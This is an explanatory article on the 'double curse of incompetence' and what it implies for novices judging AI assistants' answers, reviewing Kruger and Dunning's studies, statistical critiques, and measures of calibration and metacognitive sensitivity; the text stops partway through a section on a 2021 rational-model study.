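# The double curse of incompetence when novices evaluate AI answers

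## The double curse argument and the terms used to test it

The double curse of incompetence, or dual burden, is the claim that people who lack the knowledge to answer a question correctly also lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer to it. Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed it in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, where they called it a dual burden, to explain why students who did badly on tests of grammar, logic and humour thought they had done rather well. *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence* (2003), by Dunning, Kruger and two colleagues, described poor performers as "doubly cursed".

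The double curse claim is an explanation for the Dunning-Kruger pattern and is easy to confuse with the pattern itself. In this pattern, low scorers overestimate their performance most, while high scorers estimate theirs more closely or too low. Researchers have found the pattern in many settings, but some who accept it deny that the double curse causes it.

The claim now also applies to AI assistants, chatbots that answer almost any question, because they give people answers they could not have produced themselves. If recognising an error takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, these people cannot tell when the assistant is wrong, so it helps them produce an answer but not judge it. Here, a "novice" is a person who knows little about the subject of the question, however skilled they are at using AI. A programmer who builds language models is a novice when she asks one about her grandmother's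 heart medication.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Answering questions in a field correctly takes certain knowledge.
2. Recognising errors in that field takes the same knowledge.
3. Novices lack that knowledge.
4. So novices make errors, and they do not notice them.

Kruger and Dunning argued that unnoticed errors lead to inflated self-assessment because people usually give the answer that seems most reasonable to them. Someone who cannot see what is wrong with their answer therefore has no reason to think they did badly.

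Hardly anyone disputes step 1, and step 3 is close to a definition of the word "novice". Kruger and Dunning treated incompetence as a matter of degree and specific to particular fields, so someone can be a novice in one field without being one in others. The dispute is over step 2. Its best example is grammar, where a person needs to know the same rules, at least tacitly, to write a grammatical sentence and to spot an ungrammatical one. Kruger and Dunning meant step 2 to apply to judging other people's work as well as one's own. Without that extension, the argument would have no bearing on answers written by a machine.

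The strength of step 2 depends on its wording. Kruger and Dunning wrote in 1999 that the skills are "often the very same". In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) made the stronger claim that in many areas of life, judging a response takes exactly the same expertise as choosing it. Both versions leave room for exceptions, and the 1999 paper gives some. Basketball coaches understand a game that they cannot play well, and art appraisers can value fine calligraphy that they could not produce. Because they lack only the physical ability, they can judge far better than they can perform. It is harder to say whether a similar gap exists in purely intellectual work, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

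The argument has a strong reading, that novices cannot detect errors at all, and a weak reading, that they detect fewer errors than experts do. The weak reading fits Kruger and Dunning's statement that people who lack the one ability are deficient in the other. A single experiment in which novices catch some mistakes would refute only the strong reading.

Step 2 has some formal support, at least where people judge their own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe someone who guesses on every trial of a two-choice task. Half of the answers are right, but only by chance, so introspection can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, state more generally that a person or machine has the same information for judging an answer as for producing it, which limits how good the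 judgment can be. They allow that the judgment can exceed this limit if new information arrives after the answer is given and before it is judged. Looking the answer up would be an example.

### Three judgments that people run together

Suppose a man with no training in tax asks an AI assistant twenty questions and uses the answers to fill in his return. He can judge whether a particular answer is right, how many of the twenty he got right, and whether the assistant is a reliable source on tax. Writers on the double curse often conflate these judgments, although a person can make one well and another badly.

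People's overall estimate of their score need not depend on their judgments of single answers. According to Dunning and his colleagues in the 2003 article, people base the estimate partly on what they already believe about their skills, and those beliefs often have little to do with how they perform. Someone who usually scores about 65 percent could correctly estimate 13 out of 20 on a new test without knowing which 13 answers were right. Another person may be able to tell her good answers from her shaky ones but still estimate too high a total, because she thinks she is good at this kind of test.

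Trust in a source does not require the ability to judge its answers. Most patients cannot assess a diagnosis, but they can have decent reasons to rely on the doctor, such as her licence or her record. With AI, the equivalent would be a published accuracy figure. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that such figures give users broad guidance about a system but not about a particular answer. Accepting wrong AI answers is overreliance, and rejecting right ones is underreliance. A high opinion of oneself can evidently lead to underreliance as well as overreliance. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have taken.

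### What an AI assistant changes

A novice without an assistant has to produce an answer and then judge it, and an assistant takes over the first task. Step 1 of the argument then loses its force, because correct answers no longer depend on what the user knows. The harm from poor judging now depends on how often the assistant errs, so a novice with a very accurate assistant may do well while judging badly.

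Koch also observes that a novice's essay used to read like a novice's essay, so the novice could learn something about his own competence from its quality. An AI assistant can give the same person prose that looks like an expert's. The quality of the answer is then no evidence of what he knows, although he may go on treating it as if it were. Koch's paper synthesizes other people's experiments and reports none of its own, but this point hardly needs experimental support.

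Kruger and Dunning noted that people do not overestimate themselves at everything. Most know that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. To overestimate themselves, people must know enough to come up with an answer that seems plausible. Dunning calls this a threshold condition, and gives heart surgery as a case where almost everyone falls below the threshold and knows it. An AI assistant will translate the proverb on request, so it seems that novices now have plausible answers in the fields where having none used to warn them that they lacked the knowledge, though they may still remember that they don't know Slovenian.

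The double curse argument is in one respect weaker for AI answers than for a person's own. When a novice makes a mistake, the gap in his knowledge that caused it also hides it from him. An AI assistant's mistake has some other cause, so the novice will not necessarily miss it. He can catch it if it concerns something he happens to know or contradicts something he can see for himself, even if he could not have written the rest of the answer.

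Li and Steyvers worked out the best policy for someone who must either keep her own answer or take the assistant's, where the assistant also reports how confident it is. She should take the assistant's answer whenever its chance of being right, given that confidence, is at least as high as her own. Someone who is merely guessing should therefore take it every time. Her final accuracy then equals the assistant's, however well the assistant's confidence tracks its errors, because she has nothing better to switch to. This result depends on there being only two options. If she can also consult a reference work or a second adviser, the reported confidence becomes useful again because, as Servajean and Servajean suggest, it would let people focus their checking on the outputs that the system marks as unreliable.

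### Overestimation, calibration and sensitivity

Researchers test these claims with a few measures, which one example can illustrate. A woman answers 20 questions with an AI assistant's help, gets 13 right, and afterwards estimates that she got 17. These figures are close to the averages that Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* for people who solved law-school admission problems with ChatGPT.

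Overestimation is the estimated score minus the actual score, here 17 − 13 = 4. It measures the overall judgment and doesn't show which answers she doubted.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose that after each question the woman said she was 80 percent sure. Since 65 percent of her answers were right, she is overconfident by 15 points. (Her estimate of 17 out of 20 amounts to 85 percent, which is a different figure again. Nothing forces the two to agree.)

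Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. She said 80 every time, so her sensitivity is zero. If someone tells her that people overrate themselves on this test and she lowers every rating to 65, her calibration becomes perfect. But her sensitivity is still zero, so she is no better able to find the seven mistakes.

Servajean and Servajean give the opposite case, a person who reports 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 99 percent in every wrong one. This person's calibration is very poor, but their sensitivity is perfect because a reader could use the ratings to pick out every error. Li and Steyvers point out that a simple adjustment to an AI system's scores afterwards can often repair calibration, whereas improving sensitivity usually requires changing the system or its training. Similarly, a general warning to people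 to be less confident lowers all their ratings together, which doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUC is the chance that the right one received the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Say that our woman had instead given 90 percent to ten of her right answers and three of her wrong ones, and 60 percent to the other three right and four wrong. There are 13 × 7 = 91 pairs. In 40 of them the right answer has the higher rating, in 42 the ratings tie, and in 9 the wrong answer is ahead. So

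AUC = (40 + 21) / 91 ≈ 0.67.

That is well short of perfect but still useful, because rechecking only the seven answers she rated at 60 would cover four of her seven errors. The name comes from a graph that plots the share of right answers above each possible cut-off between "sure" and "unsure" against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the resulting curve is the same number. When the ratings for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with means *d* standard deviations apart, Li and Steyvers use the formula AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Curves that coincide (*d* = 0) give 0.5, and a separation of one standard deviation gives about 0.76.

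The AUC is attractive mainly because a general lean towards high or low ratings does not alter it. However, Fleming and Lau explain that it tends to rise with ability at the task. This matters for the double curse, because a novice with a low AUC may simply know little about the subject and have no special defect of self-knowledge. Their remedy is a ratio called metacognitive efficiency, which is the task ability an ideal judge would need to produce the person's confidence ratings, divided by the task ability the person actually has. A ratio of 1 means that she uses everything she knows when she rates her confidence, and 0.7 means that she fails to use 30 percent of it. If the double curse is right, novices could have low sensitivity but ordinary efficiency. Someone who knows the subject but fails to apply that knowledge to her own answers would have low efficiency. Servajean and Servajean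 caution that recent work has questioned whether the ratio is wholly independent of ability. AI help makes the ratio even harder to interpret, because the answers then draw on the assistant's knowledge while the confidence draws largely on the user's.

Instead of collecting confidence ratings, some researchers put a deliberate mistake, called a planted error, into an AI answer and count how many people notice it. The count means little unless they also record how often people reject correct answers, since someone who rejects every answer will catch every error.

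### Four views and five questions

Kruger and Dunning hold that answering and judging need the same knowledge. Critics writing for the British Psychological Society attribute the Dunning-Kruger pattern to statistical artefacts, chiefly regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme estimates. Others dispute step 2 directly, saying that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A fourth group, whose view is close to that of Fernandes and colleagues, locates the problem in monitoring, which means keeping track of how well one's own work is going, including work done with AI. Experts can fail at that too. The four groups disagree about whether AI help makes people overestimate themselves more, how often novices catch wrong AI answers, and how much subject knowledge helps people catch them. They also disagree about which outside checks, such as running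 code or opening a cited source, work for people who do not know the subject, and whether those people's self-monitoring can be restored without teaching them the subject.

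## The case that answering and judging need the same knowledge

Psychologists knew before 1999 that beginners judge poorly. Physics novices misjudge which problems are hard, and weak tennis players are worse than strong ones at telling whether a shot has worked. Kruger and Dunning explained this by proposing that judging draws on the same knowledge as doing, and they made four predictions. Low scorers would overestimate themselves much more than high scorers. They would also be worse at recognising good work, including other people's. Seeing better work would not correct their view of themselves, because they could not tell that it was better, but teaching them the subject would. The overestimation became famous, but the predictions about other people's work and about teaching matter more for someone reading an AI's answer.

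### Four studies of Cornell students

Kruger and Dunning tested undergraduates at Cornell University, then asked them to rank themselves against their fellow students on a percentile scale, where 50 meant average and 99 meant the very top. In three of the four studies, the students also estimated how many questions they had got right. The table shows the results for the quarter of students with the lowest scores.

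| Study | Task | Students (lowest quarter) | Actual percentile | Own estimate of ability | Own estimate of test rank | Number right: estimated / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rating 30 jokes | 65 (16) | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| 2 | 20 logic questions | 45 (11) | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 / 9.6 |
| 3 | 20 grammar questions | 84 (17) | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 / 9.2 |
| 4 | 10 card-selection problems | 140 (37) | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 / 0.3 |

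In the humour study, Kruger and Dunning scored students by how closely their ratings of the jokes matched those of professional comedians. Eight comedians replied, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. They conceded that humour may be a matter of taste, so they then tested logic and grammar, where answers are right or wrong.

On average, the students in the logic study were not overconfident about their scores, estimating 13.3 questions right out of 20 when they had 12.9. The lowest quarter guessed far too high and the highest quarter guessed too low (14.0 when they had 16.9), so the errors roughly cancelled out. High scorers also ranked themselves too low in all four studies. Kruger and Dunning attribute this to a different mistake, that high scorers assume other people found the test as easy as they did. The grammar study fits this account well.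 Its top quarter estimated their own scores closely, at 16.9 right when they had 16.4, but put their test performance at the 70th percentile when it was at the 89th.

Low scorers did have some inkling of how they had done. Across the whole grammar group, estimated and actual scores correlated at .54, so estimates rose with ability, only much too slowly. (Statistical critics read that shallow slope very differently.)

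The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Dunning reports in his 2011 chapter that the weakest quarter of teams at a college debating tournament thought they were winning nearly 60 percent of their matches but won 22 percent. He and his colleagues also tested whether low scorers privately knew how poorly they had done. They offered students $30 for estimating their score on a logic quiz to within 5 percent and $100 for getting it exactly right. The money did not make the estimates more accurate, and nobody won the $100.

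### Grading other people's grammar tests

In the second half of the grammar study, Kruger and Dunning came closest to testing how people judge answers they did not write. Four to six weeks after the test, the 17 lowest and 19 highest scorers came back. Each received five tests completed by other students and estimated how many questions each student had answered correctly. The graders knew that the five tests covered the range of scores in the group.

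Kruger and Dunning correlated each grader's five marks with the five true scores. The average correlation was .37 for the low scorers and .66 for the high scorers. The low scorers' marks were off by a total of 17.4 points over the five tests and the high scorers' by 9.2, or about 3.5 and 1.8 points per 20-question test.

Students who were bad at grammar were worse at judging other people's grammar, but they could still judge it to some extent. A correlation of .37 supports the weak reading of the double curse, that novices detect fewer errors than experts do, and counts against the strong one. However, the comparison involves only 36 people, and each correlation rests on only five tests, so a repeat could easily find a much narrower or wider gap. The graders also gave each test only a total score, so there is no way to tell which mistakes they missed.

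After the grading, the students reviewed their own tests and rated themselves again. High scorers raised their estimated test rank from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, presumably because they had now seen how the others did. Low scorers had just seen tests that were mostly better than their own, but their estimates barely changed. In figures Dunning reprinted in 2011, their estimated test rank went from 60.5 to 65.4 and their estimated grammar ability from 66.8 to 63.2, and neither change was statistically significant. Dunning also cites research on medical trainees who watched videos of other trainees interviewing patients. The good interviewers then brought their self-ratings closer to what their supervisors thought of them, but the poor ones did not.

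### Why better work is hard to recognise

*On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) extended the claim from self-judgment to the judgment of expertise in general. Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, which Dunning calls the problem of the "flawed evaluator". Such people overlook genius in others as well as their own incompetence. Dunning and the psychologist Jeremy Cone argued that people recognise those who know less than they do more readily than those who know more. They called this the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed.

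A simple model shows why one would expect this asymmetry. Take a grader who can answer the 10 easiest of 20 questions and who marks other people's tests by comparing them with her own answers. Assume that everyone gets the questions right up to some level of difficulty and wrong beyond it, and that no two people make the same mistake. Someone with 4 right agrees with her on those 4 and receives a mark of 4, which is correct. Someone with 15 right agrees with her on only 10, because she has the harder questions wrong, and receives a mark of 10. So does someone with a perfect 20. In general,

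mark = the smaller of the person's true score and the grader's own score.

Someone who judges answers with the same knowledge she uses to produce her own can rank people who know less than she does, but not people who know more, because when a better-informed person's answer differs from hers, she thinks that person is wrong.

Real graders are less mechanical, especially on questions where they know they guessed, but the model fits the results of the grammar study. The low-scoring graders got about 9 questions right, and the tests they marked averaged about 13, so most of the differences between those tests lay above their level. The high scorers, who got about 16 right, could distinguish between tests across most of the range. If people judge AI assistants in the same way, a novice should be able to tell a bad assistant from a passable one but not a passable one from an excellent one.

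Dunning applies this argument to advice-taking and to the "wisdom of crowds", or pooling many people's judgments. Pooling goes wrong when too few members of the group can recognize the best idea. A majority of novices would then outvote the one person who had the answer.

### Training in logic

The card-selection problems in Study 4 come from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. A typical problem shows four cards, say A, 7, B and 4, and states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other. The student must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a card with a vowel on one side and an even number on the other would break the rule.

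After the students had done ten such problems and estimated their scores, Kruger and Dunning randomly picked half of them to spend about ten minutes on a packet that taught the method. The other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then went back through their own test, marking each answer as right or wrong. Among the lowest quarter, those with training judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and those without it judged 3.5 correctly. The trained low scorers also lowered their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, which was close to the truth. Their estimate of their percentile rank fell from the 51st to the 32nd, which was still too high. The untrained low scorers slightly raised their estimate of problems solved, from 5.8 to 6.3.

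Training moved the two groups' estimates of their rank in opposite directions, and both became more accurate. Those in the top quarter who received training raised their estimate from the 78th percentile to the 87th, close to their actual rank of about the 90th, so the packet did not simply make everyone more pessimistic by revealing how tricky the task was.

The figures of 9.3 and 3.5 are weaker evidence than they look, though. The lowest quarter had solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten, so nearly all their answers were wrong. A student who marks six of those ten answers as right will judge about four correctly, whichever six she chooses. Another student who has merely heard that nearly everyone fails this test can mark all ten as wrong and judge almost all of them correctly. In this group, then, the measure of judging skill is nearly the same as the measure of overestimation. It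 cannot show that training improved metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The same problem affects Kruger and Dunning's further analysis, which found that judging skill accounted for the whole effect of training on the low scorers' self-estimates.

The study shows that subject knowledge is enough to reveal the errors. The double curse also requires that such knowledge be necessary, which the study does not show. Testing that would take another group of low scorers who got a different kind of help instead of training, such as the average test score or an answer key.

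### The paradox of the cure

If the double curse is right, the way to make people see their incompetence is to teach them the skill, which also makes them competent. Dunning and colleagues' *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence* acknowledges this paradox and leaves open whether people can ever find their blind spots without outside help.

The paradox makes the remedy awkward for users of AI. A woman who asks an assistant about her grandmother's heart medication could learn enough cardiology to check the reply, but by then she would have little need to ask. The remedy also depends on people wanting it. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), a printed talk and conversation, describes business students who took a test of emotional intelligence, heard their results, and were then offered a half-price book on the subject. In the top quarter, 64 percent wanted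 the book, compared with only 20 percent in the bottom quarter. Dunning blames ego. The double curse alone cannot explain the difference, because the students already knew their results.

### What people notice depends on what they know

Some of the best support for this view comes from research on particular mistakes. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves alongside an instructor. The students spotted about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors spotted more than six. Of the errors the instructors spotted, the students caught 92 percent of those involving gloves, but only 24 percent of those involving cleaning solutions and 15 percent of those involving swabs. They evidently knew the rules about gloves but not those about swabs. A general weakness in judgment would not produce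 such uneven results. Even within one field, then, knowing that someone is a novice only roughly predicts which mistakes they will catch.

Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. Deanna Caputo and David Dunning had people search a grid of letters for as many words as they could find. On average, participants thought they had missed 18 words when they had missed 154, and their guesses were unrelated to the true number. Caputo and Dunning also asked psychology graduate students to criticise the methods of four studies, after adding a different number of flaws to each. The students' ratings of their own critiques did not reflect how many flaws they had missed, and they lowered the ratings once they saw the list. This task resembles reviewing an AI answer, because the students were looking for errors in other people's work. They also had some training, which suggests that the curse, if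 it exists, affects people well above beginner level.

Patton and Dunning tested more directly how well people judge claims they did not write. Participants read science headlines and said whether each was true. For example, half saw that pure alcohol contains more calories than fat, and half saw the reverse. If people had no bias towards agreeing, the share who said "true" would average 50 percent across the two versions, but it was well above that. People who did better on a science quiz were somewhat better at accepting true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. Dunning concludes that expertise gives people "the ability to spot falsity". He presented this as research in progress and gave no figures, so it deserves less weight than the published studies. If the finding holds up, novices' lack of knowledge will impair their judgment mainly when an AI assistant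 is wrong.

Knowing more does not always improve judgment, and a little learning can make it worse. At the end of a course on psychology and law, 83 percent of the students claimed some knowledge of concepts that Dunning's team had made up, far more than in a comparison class. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning said that experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but are even more confident than novices when they are wrong. Many studies find that strong performers are better at predicting which of their answers are right, but Dunning acknowledges in his 2011 chapter that two studies found no such difference.

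Dunning's team also has experiments under way in which people are confident in both their right and wrong answers, but a second person checking the answers spots the mistakes. If the second person knows no more than the first, this would be a problem for the double curse, since it would mean people miss an error partly because they made it. Someone reading an AI answer is in the second person's position.

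### Choosing an expert instead of an answer

Philosophers came to the same difficulty from another direction. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice cannot settle the question himself, and much of what the experts say is "esoteric", meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can assess it. Goldman did not conclude that the choice must be blind. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

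- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two experts by people qualified to make them, including credentials;
- signs of interests or bias;
- the experts' track records.

A novice usually cannot follow the experts' arguments, but he may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps evading them. Goldman accepted this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warned that a quick, smooth manner may be only style. He was also wary of relying on how many people agree, because a hundred people who all repeat one teacher's opinion add no support to it. Agreement matters only to the extent that the others formed their views at least partly on their own.

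He thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that is esoteric today can become plain to everyone later. Only an astronomer can work out that an eclipse will occur on a certain date, but on that date anyone can see whether it does. A novice who has watched several such predictions come true has good grounds for trusting the astronomer on questions the novice cannot check.

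Some of this evidence is weaker when the answers come from AI assistants. They write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so an answer's style is a poor guide to its accuracy. Agreement between two assistants also means less if they were trained on much the same text, because their answers are not independent. Track records remain more useful, at least in subjects where someone has been able to score the answers.

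C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) examines subjects where track records are least useful. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if recognising an expert in it requires expertise in that field. Such a field has no test of expertise that an outsider could apply, and no link to another field that has one. Car repair is not an island, since the owner can see whether the car starts. Moral and aesthetic judgment are more plausible candidates.

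Nguyen argued that a beginner on an island can sometimes find an expert, but can also end up in what he calls a runaway echo chamber. A person with poor judgment picks advisers with the same faults, learns from them, and becomes more confident in those faults. This would happen to the grader in the model above, because she would give the highest mark to the person whose answers match hers, mistakes included.

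Goldman's novice and Nguyen's islander both lack the knowledge to judge an answer directly. Whether that leaves them helpless depends on whether outsiders can see success in the field. The psychologists' account of the double curse leaves out such differences between fields because it covers only what the judge knows.

### How far the grammar and logic results carry

Dunning still limits the account as he and Kruger did in 1999. He told Nautilus that people should worry most where performance and judgment overlap, and that in logic the two are "practically the same thing".

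Kruger and Dunning's choice of tasks creates a further difficulty, because the students did not have to produce anything in any of the four studies. They rated jokes, decided whether part of a sentence in the grammar test was correct as it stood or needed one of four other wordings, and picked from the cards on show in the card problems. These are all judging tasks. When the low scorers came back to grade other people's grammar tests, they were in effect answering the same questions again and comparing, so it would have been surprising if they had graded well.

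The studies therefore show that people who judge poorly in one way also judge poorly in another. They cannot show whether someone who is unable to produce an answer can still recognise a good one, because no participant was in a position to demonstrate it. Even in language, where Kruger and Dunning find their favourite example, people can often recognise what they cannot produce. Most people understand many words that they never use, and someone who reads French comfortably may be unable to write a decent letter in it. Such a person could not translate a contract into French, but could well notice that an assistant's translation had left out a clause.

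The knowledge needed to answer a question and the knowledge needed to judge the answer should overlap almost completely for some AI answers and only slightly for others. A novice who asks whether an argument is valid, or which statistical test suits her data, has to know the rule to see that the reply breaks it. Other questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, so a novice who could not answer them may still be able to judge the reply. Many everyday answers mix the two. A reply about a tenancy dispute may cite a statute that the reader can look up, state a deadline that she can compare with her lease, and then draw a legal conclusion that she cannot assess.

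## The case that the pattern is noise plus general overconfidence

Kruger and Dunning took their lowest scorers' inflated estimates as a sign that those students could not see their own mistakes. Critics argue that the same results would appear if everyone judged themselves equally badly, because people know little about how well they have done and so make similar guesses, which are usually too high. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, call this the noise-plus-bias account.

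### How equal blindness produces unequal errors

Suppose that everyone who takes a test estimates their percentile by one rule:

estimate = 60 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50).

Someone of average ability says 60, which is 10 points too high. Because of the 0.2, a person who ranks 10 points above another places herself only 2 points higher. People in the bottom quarter have an average true percentile of 12.5 but estimate 52.5 on average, which is 40 points too high. People in the top quarter average 87.5 but estimate 67.5, which is 20 points too low. This is the Dunning-Kruger pattern, even though everyone follows the same rule. People near the 62nd percentile estimate their rank almost perfectly, but only because the rule's estimate happens to match their true rank.

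Nobody in the example judges their own skill well. Two people who are 75 percentile points apart place themselves only 15 points apart. The critics accept that people judge their own skill poorly, and dispute only the claim that unskilled people judge it worst.

The rule assumes the slope of 0.2 without explaining it, but a similar slope would appear if people of all abilities misjudged their own answers at the same rate. Suppose that on a 20-question test, everyone mistakes 40 percent of their wrong answers for right and 40 percent of their right answers for wrong. A person with 4 right answers will count 4 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.4 = 8.8 as right, and a person with 16 will count 16 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 11.2. The counts are this close because the low scorer has 12 more wrong answers that could be mistaken for right ones, so each additional right answer raises the count by only 0.2.

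### Regression and the better-than-average effect

Joachim Krueger (not to be confused with Justin Kruger) and Mueller published the first major critique, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They repeated the experiment and tested measures of self-insight, but none explained the difference between low and high scorers. They instead proposed two causes, regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect, which is people's general tendency to rate themselves above the middle. When they statistically removed either one, low scorers' estimates of themselves were no longer less accurate than high scorers'.

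In the worked example, removing either ingredient breaks the pattern. If the 60 becomes 50, so that people are not optimistic on average, the bottom quarter overestimate by 30 and the top quarter underestimate by 30. If the 60 stays but the 0.2 becomes 1, everyone overestimates by the same 10 points. Cobeta and Greenberg (2024), in *Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?*, found much the same two ingredients by simulation. They add that guessing close to the average can be rational for someone with little evidence about their own skill.

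Luck on the test increases the regression. A student who guesses badly on a few questions may land in the bottom quarter, so an estimate that fits his real ability looks inflated. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* attributes the pattern to "double dipping", in which researchers use the same score to rank people and to measure the error in their estimates. When Krueger and Mueller corrected two datasets for the unreliability of the tests, much of the misestimation disappeared.

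Researchers can avoid double dipping by ranking people on one set of questions and measuring their errors on another. McIntosh and colleagues did this with 151 students and graduates, and the less skilled still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and error in estimated rank, so luck on the test cannot fully explain the pattern. But using separate questions does not remove the noise in people's estimates of themselves, and the noise-plus-bias account relies mainly on that noise.

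### Easy tests and hard tests

If the common guess drives the pattern, changing the guess should change who appears to misjudge their rank. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006), using trivia questions and a word game that they made to seem either easy or hard. According to the summary of the three studies in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), a reply by Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues that Dunning and Kruger co-wrote, people's estimates of their rank depended little on how they had performed and heavily on which version they got. After an easy task everyone thought they had done well compared with others, so the top scorers looked accurate and the bottom scorers looked overconfident. After a hard task everyone thought they had done badly, so the bottom scorers were the accurate ones.

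The same rule reproduces both results if the average guess changes and the 0.2 stays the same. The table gives the error, in percentile points, for each quarter of test-takers.

| Quarter | True percentile | Average guess 60 | Average guess 50 | Average guess 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | +40 | +30 | +20 |
| Second | 37.5 | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| Third | 62.5 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Highest | 87.5 | −20 | −30 | −40 |

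In *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, Moore and Small (2007) give an explanation for why the guess moves that doesn't assume anyone is vain. People usually know more about their own performance than about other people's. Someone who does badly on a hard quiz knows it but has little idea how the others did, so she reasonably assumes they did less badly. The others reason the same way, so they all place themselves below average.

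Ehrlinger and colleagues pointed out that Kruger and Dunning's tests were not easy. Students averaged 66 percent on the grammar test and 49 percent on the card problems, yet the lowest scorers still ranked themselves above average. This is a serious objection, but Burson and colleagues' argument depends on how hard a test seems, and a student who has misunderstood the card problems may find them easy.

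Burson and colleagues' findings also concern people's estimates of their rank, which depend on how well they think others did. Kruger and Dunning had already said that high scorers misjudge other people, so a high scorer who ranks herself too low after a hard test may still know exactly how many questions she got right. Estimates of raw scores are better evidence in this dispute.

### Exams, debates and money

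Ehrlinger and colleagues asked people to estimate both their scores and their ranks. Instead of laboratory games, they used course exams and debating tournaments, where people had experience and past results to go on. They corrected for the unreliability of the tests, as Krueger and Mueller had, and concluded that statistical artefacts did not account for the pattern. They also combined data from several studies and found that low scorers overestimated their ranks mostly because they misjudged their own performance, and hardly at all because they misjudged their peers.

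Their best-known evidence is that cash rewards did not improve low scorers' estimates. This suggests that low scorers are not merely unwilling to admit how badly they did, but it is also consistent with noise plus bias, because people who have little idea how they did cannot give a better estimate for money. The finding about misjudging one's own performance is consistent with noise plus bias too. In the 20-question example, the person with 4 right answers overestimates her score by nearly 5, even though she has no less insight into her performance than the person with 16.

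Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, still see a role for motive. After participants had solved visual puns, but before they estimated their performance, the experimenters changed how much the task seemed to reflect on them. The pattern was weaker when the task seemed to reflect on them less. Participants' knowledge of puns can't have changed in those few minutes, so something other than lack of knowledge must have caused some of the overestimation.

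### Tests that regression cannot imitate

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for predictions that separate the two accounts when people's self-assessments are plotted against their measured ability and a line is fitted. If less able people assess themselves with more error, the points should scatter more widely around the line at the low end than at the high end. The line should also bend, because self-assessment would track ability more closely among more able people. If the pattern is noise plus general overconfidence, the line should be straight and the scatter even.

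"The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact" compared the measured intelligence of 929 people with their own estimates of it. If less able people were worse at judging themselves, their estimates would scatter more widely around the trend line, and the line would curve. Neither prediction held, since the correlation between ability and the size of the scatter was practically zero (−0.05) and the line was straight.

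Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how the two researchers turned participants' answers into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show where they stood compared with other people, and the researchers counted each box as 5 IQ points, from 40 to 160. Someone who marked box 20 received a self-assessed IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred reaches. Hiller thinks this person more likely meant "better than about 80 percent of people", which is an IQ of about 112. If he is right, the boxes near either end should be further apart than those in the middle, and uneven spacing can hide or create a bend.

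Hiller admits that he has not shown the recoding to be wrong, because he is guessing what people meant by their marks. His examples concern the gap between self-assessed and true IQ, but the scatter test measures distance from the fitted line, so it is unclear which way his correction would move the result. Only reanalyzing the original answers could resolve this.

Later studies of intelligence found at most a small effect. Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden repeated the study in *Reevaluating the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), which the research site Clearer Thinking counts among the papers that found limited support for the effect. In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2024), Gignac described its influence as negligible and confined to a limited segment of the population, which Clearer Thinking identifies as people with very low IQ scores.

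All of this bears only loosely on the double curse, because Gignac and Zajenkowski asked people how intelligent they were in general. Someone can estimate that from school reports and family opinion without judging whether a particular answer is right.

### Two models and 7,000 tests

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, addressed the question more directly by repeating Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic studies on a far larger scale. They analysed 3,515 grammar tests and 3,543 logic tests taken online, and fitted a mathematical model of each account to the results.

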